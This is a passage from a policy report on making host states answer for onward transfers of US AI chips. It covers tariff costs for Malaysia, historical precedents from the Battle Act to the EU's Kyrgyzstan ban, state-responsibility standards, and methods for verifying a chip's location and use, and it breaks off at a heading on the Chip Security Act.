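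A tariff avoids this objection because the United States collects it at its own border from its own importers. A refusal to sell chips also avoids it. A host state can still object that the purpose is to make it write American policy into its own law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered US economic pressure on Nicaragua, including an end to aid, a 90 per cent cut in its sugar quota and a trade embargo. The court did not find that these measures broke the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but it found that the embargo violated a treaty between the two countries. A host state's best legal protection is therefore likely to be its own treaties with the United States. Singapore, for example, has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004.

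The objection is strongest against secondary sanctions, because they can punish a Malaysian bank for serving a Chinese customer in a transaction that is legal in both countries. The United States has a territorial link if the payment was in dollars and passed through New York, but if it was in ringgit, the only link is the threat to close the bank's American accounts. A host state's consent would remove much of the difficulty, which is another reason the unratified clause in the Malaysian agreement matters.

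### What 10 percentage points would cost Malaysia

Malaysia exported about 200 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2024, out of 325 billion in total trade between the two countries, according to a news report reposted by BRICS Info. That was about $44 billion at that year's exchange rate. If the United States added 10 percentage points to the 10 per cent tariff that Malaysian goods have faced since July 2026, and the tariff covered all of them, the rate would be 20 per cent.

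The cost depends on how far Malaysian exporters cut their prices and how many American buyers go elsewhere. Almazora cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that about 90 per cent of the cost of the 2025 tariffs fell on American businesses and households. Those tariffs hit most countries at once. If only Malaysia faced the increase, buyers could switch to Vietnamese or Mexican suppliers, and Malaysian exporters might have to absorb more of it. The cost to Malaysia is roughly:

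cost = price cut on goods still sold + local share of the value of lost sales

The table assumes that 60 per cent of the value of an exported good is Malaysian wages, profits and materials, and that exporters find no other customers for the sales they lose. In the first column, a 1 per cent rise in the price to American buyers reduces sales by 1 per cent. In the other two columns, the same rise reduces sales by about 3 per cent.

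| | Few buyers switch; exporters absorb a tenth | Many switch; exporters absorb a tenth | Many switch; exporters absorb half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in exporters' prices | 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| Fall in the quantity sold | 7 per cent | 21 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Yearly cost to Malaysia | 11 billion ringgit | 26 billion ringgit | 22 billion ringgit |
| Share of Malaysia's 2024 GDP | 0.6 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
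| Extra cost to US buyers who stay | 16 billion ringgit | 14 billion ringgit | 8 billion ringgit |

In the first case, American buyers would pay more than Malaysia would lose. In the second, Malaysia would lose 26 billion ringgit, nearly twice what American buyers would pay, mostly because it would export less. If Malaysia sold half of those lost exports to other countries, its loss would fall to about 14 billion ringgit.

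American companies would also bear part of the Malaysian loss. Electronics make up more than half of Malaysia's exports to the United States, and many of the factories are American-owned. When such a factory ships to its parent company, the buyer and seller are part of the same business, so it matters little which of them absorbs the tariff. If a third of the exports came from these factories, the American share of the extra tariff would rise from 90 to about 93 per cent. The factories would also lose profits on cancelled orders, and their Malaysian workers would lose wages.

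Washington could protect these companies by exempting electronics, as it did for many such products in 2025. If the exemption covered 60 per cent of the exports, the cost to Malaysia in the first two cases would fall to between 4 billion and 11 billion ringgit, and makers of furniture and rubber gloves would bear much of it. The data centres would pay nothing with or without the exemption, because they sell computing power and a tariff applies only to goods. The tariff would therefore not apply to Google's $15 billion project in Malaysia, which the prime minister cited in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), or to a local operator renting its chips to ByteDance.

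## Earlier attempts to make states answer for onward transfers

The United States has threatened friendly governments over goods that reach its adversaries since at least 1951. It has usually stopped at the threat or punished companies instead of governments. The closest match to the licensing rules of November 2026 is a 2007 proposal that BIS never carried out.

### American aid and the Soviet bloc

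In 1951 the United States was paying to rebuild and rearm Western Europe, where many factories still sold to the Soviet bloc. Congress responded with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act after Alabama congressman Laurie Battle. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the law, the House approved it unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, after a heated debate.

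Under the act (U.S. Congress, 1951), a government would lose all American military, economic and financial aid if it "knowingly permits" shipments of embargoed goods to the bloc. The penalty could begin 60 days after an American official drew up the list of goods. The act allowed no exception for shipments of arms and atomic materials, but for oil, transport materials and other strategic goods, the president could continue the aid if stopping it "would clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States". The president had to explain each waiver to six congressional committees and review it every quarter.

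The act settled several questions that a chip penalty would raise. It punished a government for what it knowingly allowed, so a government that smugglers had deceived was safe. But a government could also lose aid for not giving the United States enough information to judge whether it was cooperating, so American officials did not have to prove every shipment. To regain the aid, it had to satisfy the president that it had taken adequate measures to comply.

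In 1952, President Truman used the waiver for Britain, France, Italy, and Denmark, where a shipyard had delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union. Much of the trade that required waivers came from contracts signed before the act. President Eisenhower granted more waivers, and no European ally lost its aid under the law. These decisions were reasonable by the act's own test, because the aid paid for armies that the United States wanted in Europe, and weakening those armies would have helped the Soviet Union more than the tanker did.

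The United States was stricter with Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, which mattered less to American defence. In 1952 Ceylon agreed to supply China with rubber in exchange for rice, on better terms than it could get elsewhere. The United States withheld economic aid until 1956, but Ceylon kept selling the rubber and renewed the agreement in 1957.

The act's influence on the Europeans is hard to judge. Before Congress passed it, they had joined the United States in Cocom, an informal committee that agreed which goods to withhold from communist countries. The Korean War had given them their own reasons to fear Soviet power. In 1954, while the act still threatened their aid, they shortened the embargo list considerably at Britain's urging. Three years later Britain abandoned the stricter rules for trade with China, and others followed. If the threat had been making reluctant governments comply, Washington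 should have been able to prevent at least one of these changes.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, shipped large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computerised controls. The machines could cut ship propellers along nine axes, and American officials said they helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter and harder to find. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so how much damage the sale did is still disputed.

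Japan's government had not approved the sale of such machines. Toshiba Machine described them on its licence application as a simpler model. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said the Japanese system relied largely on trusting companies to fill in their applications truthfully. When a former employee of a trading firm involved in the deal informed Cocom at the end of 1985, Japanese officials questioned the company and accepted its denial. They investigated properly only in 1987, under American pressure. The government was deceived at first, but it was at fault for not looking harder after the warning.

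Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and in June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from both companies. The Reagan administration opposed the ban. In a September 1987 statement published by the American Presidency Project, it argued that the real problem was "the shortcomings of national export control systems" and that allied governments were responsible for correcting them. It therefore favoured negotiating with those governments. Some in Congress wanted to go further and penalise them. According to an administration position paper that the CIA later released, the bills would have required stricter US licensing for any Cocom member whose controls did not follow the committee's agreements.

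The law that Congress passed in August 1988 punished the companies. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and barred the US government from buying from them or their parent companies, with some exceptions. Toshiba's other products stayed on sale in American shops. Congress also wrote a standing law for later cases, which Justia reproduces. That law also penalized companies, and only if a violation had brought about a "substantial enhancement" of Soviet bloc capabilities in a field such as submarine warfare.

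By then Japan and Norway had both acted. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and police arrested two of its executives. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned. In September 1987 the Japanese parliament raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal strategic exports from three years to five, and the trade ministry hired more staff to examine applications. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and passed a new export control law in December 1987.

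The Toshiba case is the best evidence on record that a government will respond to penalties on its companies. Toshiba sold more than $2 billion worth of goods a year in the United States, while the machines sold to Leningrad had brought in about $17 million. The threat to Toshiba's American sales was enough to show Japan what was at stake, without a tariff on all Japanese exports. But Japan also depended on American forces for its defence and was already in a trade dispute with Washington over semiconductors, so it had reasons to settle the matter quickly whatever Congress did about Toshiba.

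### The United Arab Emirates and Country Group C

On 26 February 2007, BIS proposed a new category of countries, "Destinations of Diversion Concern", in a notice titled *Country Group C* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007). The criteria included a large transit trade, weak export controls, a "demonstrated inability to control diversion", and a government unwilling or unable to help intercept shipments. Exporters to a country in the group might need more licences, wait longer for them and receive more refusals. BIS named no countries and gave the public two weeks to comment.

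Most people in the field assumed the Commerce Department's proposed Country Group C was aimed at the United Arab Emirates. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, made the Emirates the main example in its *Comments on the U.S. Commerce Department's Proposed Country Group C*. The Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had sent parts for enriching uranium through Dubai to Libya. In a speech that year, quoted in Business Recorder's *UAE tightens control on export of military goods*, the BIS official Christopher Padilla complained of an "alarming lack of export oversight" and warned of unspecified measures if goods kept reaching Iran and Syria.

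The Emirates responded within weeks. On 12 March its economy minister said the government was approving an export control law written with the US Commerce Department, and that she was "very confident" of staying off the list, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S.* (2007). Later that month, the lawyer Clif Burns relayed a Financial Times report that Padilla had told US officials the Emirates would not be on it. Burns (2007) also wondered whether the oil services company Halliburton, which had just announced a move to Dubai, had influenced the decision, but offered no evidence. The country's president issued the law on 31 August (WAM, *UAE president issues law on commodities subject to import and export control*, 2007), five months after BIS had lifted the threat on the basis of a draft.

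BIS's threat probably sped up a law that was already being drafted. American officials had spent several years training their Emirati counterparts and advising on the draft. The Emirates had also joined American cargo-screening programmes in 2004 and 2005, according to the Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*, and in 2006 Congress had forced a Dubai company to give up its American ports. The wish to repair its standing in Washington gave the Emirati government a reason to finish the law even without the threat of Country Group C, in which BIS never placed any country.

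Enforcement took much longer. At a July 2010 hearing (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Transshipment and Diversion*, 2010), the subcommittee's chairman, Brad Sherman, complained that the Emirates still had no regulations or enforcement agency for the law. A State Department official, Vann Van Diepen, replied that the regulations were waiting for approval and that customs officers and police were already enforcing the law. Another member said the Emirates had closed 40 companies for breaking sanctions. BIS had one full-time officer in the country to check on American goods.

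*Iran Sanctions*, a March 2010 report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that American military and dual-use goods were still reaching Iran illegally through the Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore. The Export Law Blog noted that more than half the cases listed had used intermediaries in the Emirates. Many cases that come to court concern shipments made years before, so that share does not show that the law had failed. There is better evidence that some of the trade moved. Stephanie Lieggi and Richard Sabatini of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported in *Malaysia's Export Control Law* that traffickers used Malaysian ports noticeably more after Dubai tightened its checks. Van Diepen told the House hearing that smugglers had originally come to the Emirates because other places had restricted them.

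In July 2026 BIS eased its controls on the Emirates and described the country as "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade (Federal Register, 2026). The notice also mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, so it is difficult to tell how much of the easing the Emirates earned through better enforcement.

### The 2010 Iran law and Malaysia

Congress revived the idea in an Iran sanctions law of 1 July 2010, and this time wrote it as an instruction to the president. The provisions appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. They set out a sequence:

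1. Within 180 days, and at least once a year after that, the director of national intelligence had to name every country whose government was allowing sensitive goods to pass through to Iran.
2. The president had to designate a country as a "Destination of Diversion Concern" on finding that its government allowed "substantial diversion".
3. No later than 45 days after reporting the designation to Congress, the president had to require a licence for the kinds of goods concerned, with a presumption of denial.
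4. The president could delay the licence requirement for 12 months if the government was improving its controls, intercepting shipments and carrying out UN resolutions on Iran.

The penalty covered only goods that the president found were being diverted to Iran, so it would not have cut off a country's other imports from the United States. It applied to governments that were either unable or unwilling to stop diversion, a harsher standard than the Battle Act's "knowingly permits". A designation would end when the president certified that the country had strengthened its controls enough, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019).

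No president has publicly designated any country. A president could have designated one in a classified report to Congress, which the law allows, and then delayed the licence requirement. Without the delay, the requirement would have appeared in the public export rules, and it never has. The law's weakness was that it required the president to act only on finding "substantial" diversion, and nobody could force the president to make that finding. At the July 2010 hearing, committee member Edward Royce was already complaining that delays and "waiver after waiver" had weakened the sanctions law as a whole.

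Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act came before this American law, although Malaysia is sometimes counted as one of the law's successes. The lower house of Malaysia's parliament passed the act on 5 April 2010 and the king gave his assent on 2 June, a month before the American law existed. According to *Strategic Trade Act 2010* (2010), a summary by Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, the cabinet had decided in October 2005 to write such a law because a 2004 UN Security Council resolution required every member state to control materials for weapons of mass destruction. Members of the US Congress had been proposing a diversion list since 2009, however, so Malaysian officials may have known that one was coming.

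A more immediate reason for the law was the Nuclear Security Summit in Washington on 12 and 13 April. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*, judged that the prime minister probably did not want to arrive empty-handed. Sherman said at the hearing that the law was reportedly a condition of the prime minister's invitation. The government denied any connection with the summit, according to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2010). Malaysia took four and a half years to turn a cabinet decision into a bill, but the vote came ten days after the cabinet approved the text.

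American experts also helped draft Malaysia's export control law, Lieggi and Sabatini noted. It covers exports, brokering and goods in transit, and violators face at least five years in prison. Lieggi and Sabatini expected enforcement to be difficult, because Malaysia depends on high-tech exports and officials would hesitate to stop a shipment without clear proof that it was for a weapon. Fifteen years later, Malaysia used the act to require permits for AI chips.

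### Turkey and the F-35

In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 fighter programme for buying the S-400, a Russian air defence system. Turkey had been a partner in the programme since 2002, planned to buy about 100 of the aircraft and made more than 900 of their parts. It agreed to buy the S-400 in 2017, and American officials warned that it could not have both the S-400 and the F-35.

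The United States objected to Turkey's purchase of the Russian S-400 because the system's radar, in a country flying the F-35, could collect information that would help Russia detect the aircraft. This was not an onward transfer in the ordinary sense, since Turkey was not passing on American equipment. But the United States feared that an ally would let an adversary learn from restricted hardware, which is closer to renting out chips than to reselling them.

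The first parts of Russia's S-400 system arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019, and the White House announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme five days later. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion of future work, and that moving the production elsewhere would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. A 2017 US law called for sanctions on major buyers of Russian arms, but President Trump did not impose them until December 2020, 17 months after the delivery. The sanctions stopped US export licences for Turkey's arms procurement agency and froze the assets of its chief and three other officials, but did not target the rest of the government or the Turkish economy.

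Turkey test-fired the S-400 system in October 2020 and still owned it at the end of 2025. By then it was flying a prototype of its own fighter and had ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that President Erdoğan had asked Russia to take the S-400s back. The Kremlin denied that he had. If the report is right, the penalty may have begun to work after six years.

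Removing Turkey from the F-35 program did, however, protect the aircraft immediately, because Russia could not use Turkish radar to study jets that Turkey did not have. The sanctions on Turkey's arms agency offered no such protection and could help only if they persuaded Turkey to change course.

### The European Union and Kyrgyzstan

The European Union adopted its own version in June 2023, after sensitive European goods had been reaching Russia through neighbouring countries and trading hubs. Under the rule, the EU can ban exports of particular goods to a country that presents a continuing and especially high risk of evasion, if all 27 member governments agree. A ban is meant to be a last resort, after the EU has tried diplomacy and technical help, and then sanctions on the companies involved.

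*A Strategic Challenge* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) urged other supplier countries to publish draft rules naming "destinations of diversion concern" and to put them into force if the named countries did not act quickly, much as BIS had threatened in 2007. The report also shows that good laws are not enough. Singapore and the Emirates both scored well for their export controls (963 and 847 out of 1,300), yet American officials had named both in 2022 as common transit points for goods bound for Russia.

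For almost three years the EU did not use its power, and instead sanctioned companies in China, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Central Asia. In February 2026 the European Commission proposed using it for the first time, against Kyrgyzstan, and member states approved the proposal in April. The measure bans exports of certain computer-controlled machine tools and radio equipment to Kyrgyzstan. The country belongs to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross between them with few checks, and its imports of such goods from Europe had risen far beyond what its small economy was likely to need.

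Far more sensitive equipment had reached Russia through China, including Hong Kong, and through Turkey and the Emirates. The EU imposed its ban on Kyrgyzstan, which buys little from Europe and has few ways to retaliate. The ban is too new to show whether the Kyrgyz government will change its policy. As in Turkey's case, it could reduce the flow of goods even if the government does nothing, unless traders move their orders to Kazakhstan or Armenia.

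### Threats and penalties compared

| Case | Trigger | Penalty threatened | Penalty imposed on the state | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Act, 1951 | Government knowingly permits strategic exports to the Soviet bloc | Loss of all US aid | None on European allies; Ceylon went without aid until 1956 | Allies kept a joint embargo but loosened it; Ceylon kept selling rubber |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987–88 | Illegal sale of machine tools to a Soviet shipyard | Import bans on the companies; stricter licensing for allies with weak controls | None; three-year bans on the companies | Japan and Norway strengthened their laws in 1987 |
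| Country Group C, 2007 | Weak controls in a transit hub | More licences and more refusals | None | The Emirates passed a law that year but enforced it slowly |
| US Iran law, 2010 | Government allows substantial diversion to Iran | Presumption of denial for the goods concerned | None publicly known | No response that can be traced to the law |
| Malaysia, 2010 | Repeated smuggling through its ports | Reportedly, no invitation to a summit | None | Passed the Strategic Trade Act |
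| Turkey, 2017–20 | Purchase of a Russian air defence system | Removal from the F-35 programme; sanctions | Both | Kept the system and looked for other aircraft |
| EU and Kyrgyzstan, 2023–26 | High and continuing risk of evasion of sanctions on Russia | Ban on exports of particular goods | Ban on some machine tools and radio equipment | Too early to tell |

Japan, Norway, the Emirates and Malaysia all tightened their laws without being penalized as states. Ceylon and Turkey were penalized and carried on. A government that is willing to give way will usually do so before it is penalized, so penalties fall on the governments that care most about what they are doing. Comparing the two groups therefore makes penalties look less effective relative to threats than they are.

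The demands also differed. The Emirates and Malaysia had to pass a law that American experts had helped to write and that a UN resolution already required. Ceylon would have had to give up a good price for one of its main exports, and Turkey a weapon it had already paid for. A host state that Washington asks to inspect servers at its ports is more like the Emirates. One asked to turn away the Chinese customers of a new data centre has much more to lose, so Ceylon and Turkey are the better guide.

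These are only seven cases over 75 years, and several of the governments were under other pressures at the same time. Private warnings that succeeded may have left no public record, which would make threats look less effective than they are. The table may also overstate success, because most of the successes it lists are new laws, which are much easier to observe than a fall in smuggling. The Emirates, for example, satisfied Washington with a draft, and the regulations were still unfinished three years later.

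The record most firmly supports the narrower conclusion that US presidents have avoided punishing states they need, even under laws that Congress wrote to force them to act. They waived the Battle Act for European allies and left the 2010 designation unused. The one clear exception was Turkey, which had put the F-35 itself at risk. Weaker evidence suggests that a specific threat can get a government to finish sooner something it has already started. The Emirati cabinet approved a draft law within about a month of BIS's notice, and the Emirati president issued it six months after the notice. But some of the traffickers then moved to Malaysia, so the fall in diversion through Dubai overstates how much the threat reduced the supply reaching Iran.

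## Deciding that a state is responsible

The Battle Act of 1951 applied only to governments that knowingly permitted a forbidden shipment, while the Iran sanctions law of 2010 also covered governments that were unable to stop one. Anyone drafting a penalty for passing on AI chips would have to decide whether to include governments that cannot prevent it. American officials would also have to prove what happened inside another country, where they can seldom enter a building without its government's help.

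### Five degrees of involvement

A state's part in an onward transfer can range from making the deal to being deceived by it.

- The government itself resells or rents. A ministry with a national AI data centre might rent its idle servers to a company in Shenzhen. Ceylon's government did something similar with rubber in 1952, when it made the supply agreement with China itself.
- A state-owned company does it. A national telephone company might lease servers to Alibaba. In the 1980s the Norwegian state owned Kongsberg, which supplied the controls for the milling machines in Leningrad.
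- Officials knowingly allow it. A licensing officer might see that a private reseller's customer is in China and approve the shipment anyway. In 1952 Denmark's government let a shipyard deliver a tanker to the Soviet Union despite the threat to its American aid.
- The state fails to police it. After an informant reported Toshiba Machine in 1985, Japanese officials questioned the company and accepted its denial.
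- The state is deceived despite real effort. Its inspectors might count the servers in a data centre, check the labels and still miss a fraud. The Super Micro indictment describes such a trick, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The defendants allegedly filled the racks with non-working replicas that carried the maker's labels and serial-number stickers, and one posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

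A government can move from one of these positions to another during a single case, as Japan did when it received the informant's report. The date a government received a specific warning may therefore matter more than the date of the shipment.

### Four standards of fault

Under a direct-involvement standard, the United States would penalise a state only if its officials, or a company acting on their orders, made the transfer. A knowledge standard also covers transfers that officials knew about and could have stopped. Under a due-diligence standard, a state is also at fault if it neglected precautions that a reasonable government in its position would have taken. Under strict liability, the United States would penalise the state whenever an adversary obtains the hardware or the use of it, regardless of fault.

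| Situation | Direct involvement | Knowledge | Lack of due diligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government resells or rents | Punished | Punished | Punished | Punished |
| A state-owned company does | Only if the government ordered the deal | Only if officials knew | If the government supervised it carelessly | Punished |
| Officials knowingly allow it | Not punished | Punished | Punished | Punished |
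| The state fails to police it | Not punished | Not punished, unless it chose not to look | Punished | Punished |
| The state is deceived despite real effort | Not punished | Not punished | Not punished | Punished |

Holding a state responsible only when it is directly involved would cover very little of the trade, because private companies carry out most of it and any government could avoid responsibility by leaving it to them.

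Knowledge is a better test of blame, but using it gives officials a reason to avoid finding out. US export rules address this problem among companies by requiring an exporter that sees a "red flag" to make inquiries, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. A penalty scheme could treat governments the same way. If Washington had handed over the serial numbers of missing servers and the address where they should be, a government that sent nobody to look would count as knowing.

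Due diligence covers more cases, but it has to be defined. A published list of requirements would help: a law on goods in transit, the power to enter data centres and demand their customer lists, and a record of acting on warnings. The list should allow for a country's means, since Singapore can afford checks that a poorer country can't. It should also allow for what the government can know, which is why Malaysia's request for importers' names is relevant.

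Strict liability requires the least proof but is the hardest standard to defend as a basis for punishment. It makes more sense for precautions, such as the licence requirement that BIS placed on Singapore. A scheme could require more fault for harsher measures: risk alone for a licence requirement, a lack of due diligence for a presumption of denial, and knowledge for a country cut-off or tariffs.

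### What international law requires of a host state

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations. What ministries, police and customs officers do in their official roles counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders or take bribes. A state-owned company's conduct counts only if the company is using governmental powers, or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

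Under these rules, one corrupt customs officer could make a state directly responsible for a smuggled shipment. That works for deciding who should pay compensation, but it would be a poor reason to cut off a country's access to chips. It would be better to base penalties on what senior officials knew.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania knew about mines that British warships had struck in its waters. The court refused to presume that Albania knew just because the mines were in its territory. However, it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, because a state can't easily gather proof inside another's borders. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, so the court concluded that it must have known of the minelaying. By similar reasoning, a 60-megawatt electricity connection is good evidence that a government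 knew about a data centre, though not that it knew who was renting the chips.

The court also ruled in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, that a duty to prevent something can require a state to make the effort without requiring it to succeed. This supports a due-diligence standard over strict liability.

A host state has no general obligation under international law to enforce American export controls. Malaysia's promise to match those controls would have created a specific obligation if the trade agreement had come into force. Without such a promise, the United States may still refuse to sell chips, since a country can usually choose its customers. A tariff that broke an American treaty commitment would be harder to justify, because a state may break its own obligations in retaliation only if the other state has broken one first.

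UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, comes closest to imposing an obligation. It requires every UN member to maintain effective controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. The controls must include border checks, laws on exports, transit and re-export, controls on end users, and penalties for violations. A state with no law on goods in transit is therefore in breach, regardless of the US government's view.

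UN Security Council Resolution 1540 covers equipment that could be used to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles that deliver them, if the equipment appears on a national control list or in an international arrangement. The United States could argue that an AI chip bound for a missile laboratory qualifies. The argument is much weaker for chips that ByteDance uses to recommend videos. The resolution contains no penalty for poor enforcement, and it invites richer states to help those that lack the means. A chip penalty could best use it as a minimum standard of diligence that host states have already accepted.

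### Ten ways to check chips and their users

Avellar and Grunewald's August 2026 study covers ten methods of checking a chip's location, user or use. They looked for methods that the United States could put into practice within about a year. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry out most of them, although BIS has no system for accrediting auditors. The table lists what each method requires, what it fails to detect and the study's rating of its effectiveness.

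| Method | What it checks | What it needs | What it misses | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs | Forged papers; sales by later resellers | Low |
| On-site inspection | Location | Entry to the building and a list of serial numbers | Good replicas; chips that leave after the visit | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Location | Secure cameras inside the data centre | Faked video; sites nobody declared | Medium |
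| Video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Local staff who follow live instructions | Faked video; sites nobody declared | Medium |
| Random return requests | Location | A register of chips and a US office to receive them | Replicas and swapped serial numbers | High |
| Timing a chip's replies | Location | A secret key in each chip and trusted servers nearby | Chips in transit or storage; manipulated connections | High |
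| Closer checks on buyers | User | Ownership records and sanctions lists | Well-hidden owners; changes after the sale | Medium |
| Audits of those checks | User | Auditors and a threshold for reporting | Buyers that the exporter never reports | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Use | Company registers and accounts | Front companies with a plausible business | Low |
| Audits of rented computing power | Use | Allocation logs and bills from cloud providers | Customers who divide their work among providers | Medium |

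A "high" rating means brokers, companies using shell firms and well-funded buyers linked to a state would all find the method difficult to evade. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their judgement, not tests. They recommend combining several methods, with cheap checks running continuously and inspectors visiting when something looks wrong.

#### Shipping and sales records

Records can show that a server left a factory and arrived at a warehouse, but they get less reliable with each resale. Nvidia sells partly through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they knew what it was planning. The reseller is liable under US law, but the US may be unable to get a foreign company's records unless that company's government cooperates. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document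 checks work best for confirming that American companies are not selling directly to banned customers.

#### Inspections and end-use checks

An inspector who visits a data centre needs to know what should be there. BIS has records of what exporters have shipped, but it does not generally require companies to keep an inventory of what they hold now. Data centres approved under the Data Center Validated End User programme, however, must keep inventories and report twice a year. Even without an inventory, an inspector may notice that a building is too small for the thousands of chips it supposedly holds.

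Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to guard against replicas by looking for tampered labels and checking that the equipment works. Inspectors can also identify a powered-on chip by its built-in cryptographic key, which is much harder to copy than a label. To guard against impostors, inspectors should check on arrival that the company's representatives match the names and credentials it submitted beforehand.

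Return requests would let BIS check chips without sending inspectors to the site. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The disruption would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

If a fraction d of a company's chips is missing and BIS requests n at random, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is about:

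chance = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 29 random requests give BIS a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent are missing, BIS would need about 300 requests for the same chance. Sampling can therefore detect a large diversion easily if the register is complete. But the smuggler's best response is to keep the chips off the register, which is easiest where resellers and foreign governments do not contribute to it.

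Inspectors can miss violations when a state's declaration is incomplete. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on known facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. The agency later began to use a wider range of information about each country. Customs data and electricity use could serve a similar purpose for chips.

#### Timing a chip's replies

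To check a chip's location remotely, a trusted server sends it a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals travel through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = reply time in milliseconds × 100 kilometres

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, since a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that a chip is far away, because a congested network can also delay replies from nearby chips.

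Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer a location check from Johor on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem. Smugglers could also take over one of the trusted servers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed links could shorten the response delay, which matters most if the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds.

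The location-checking system would be cheap for a company of Nvidia's size. Developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million, and running the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100. But a chip can't reply to the servers while it is packed in a crate, and location checks don't detect rental.

#### Cloud customers

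For that, an auditor has to examine the data centre operator's business. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before BIS restricted rented computing power in November 2026, but their proposed audit would suit the new rule with one change. It measures the total work done for each customer:

operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s for a year and used them at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed would get about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is a lot of computing, but it would fall below the November rule's threshold, which depends on the speed of the chips and not on how long the customer uses them. An auditor enforcing the rule would need to see how many chips each customer had at any one time, as well as the annual bills.

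The operator's logs may identify only a shell company, so the auditor would also have to learn who owns it. Customers can divide their work among providers, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warnings as banks do about fraud. A US bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A company that profits from a suspicious customer has little reason to report that customer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues for checking who reaches advanced AI systems through the cloud, but warns that separate national rules would leave gaps between countries.

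Checking what the customer is running is harder still, and BIS would have to do this to enforce its exemption for recommender systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers trying to disguise their work. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone, either.

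The ten methods produce evidence about chips and companies, but none shows what a government knew. To find a state at fault, the United States would also need evidence about that state's officials, such as the warnings they received, the permits they signed and what they did next.

### How many inspectors BIS has

BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad in July 2026, according to testimony by its head, Jeffrey Kessler (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He asked Congress to fund 65, and to increase the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. He said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. Most of the new posts would be in the United States, where BIS wants 290 more agents (*BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*).

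The number of export control officers abroad has already risen. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) counted 11 in 2025 and said that dozens of countries had none. It also said that these officers carried out more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, when BIS was handling about 45,000 licence applications a year. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, so AI chips accounted for only some of them.

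More money would help, but hiring takes time, and the GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. With so few people abroad, BIS will depend on companies for most of its evidence and on host governments for much of its access. That is awkward for a host government if the evidence it helps BIS collect could later lead to a penalty against it.

### The Chip Security Act

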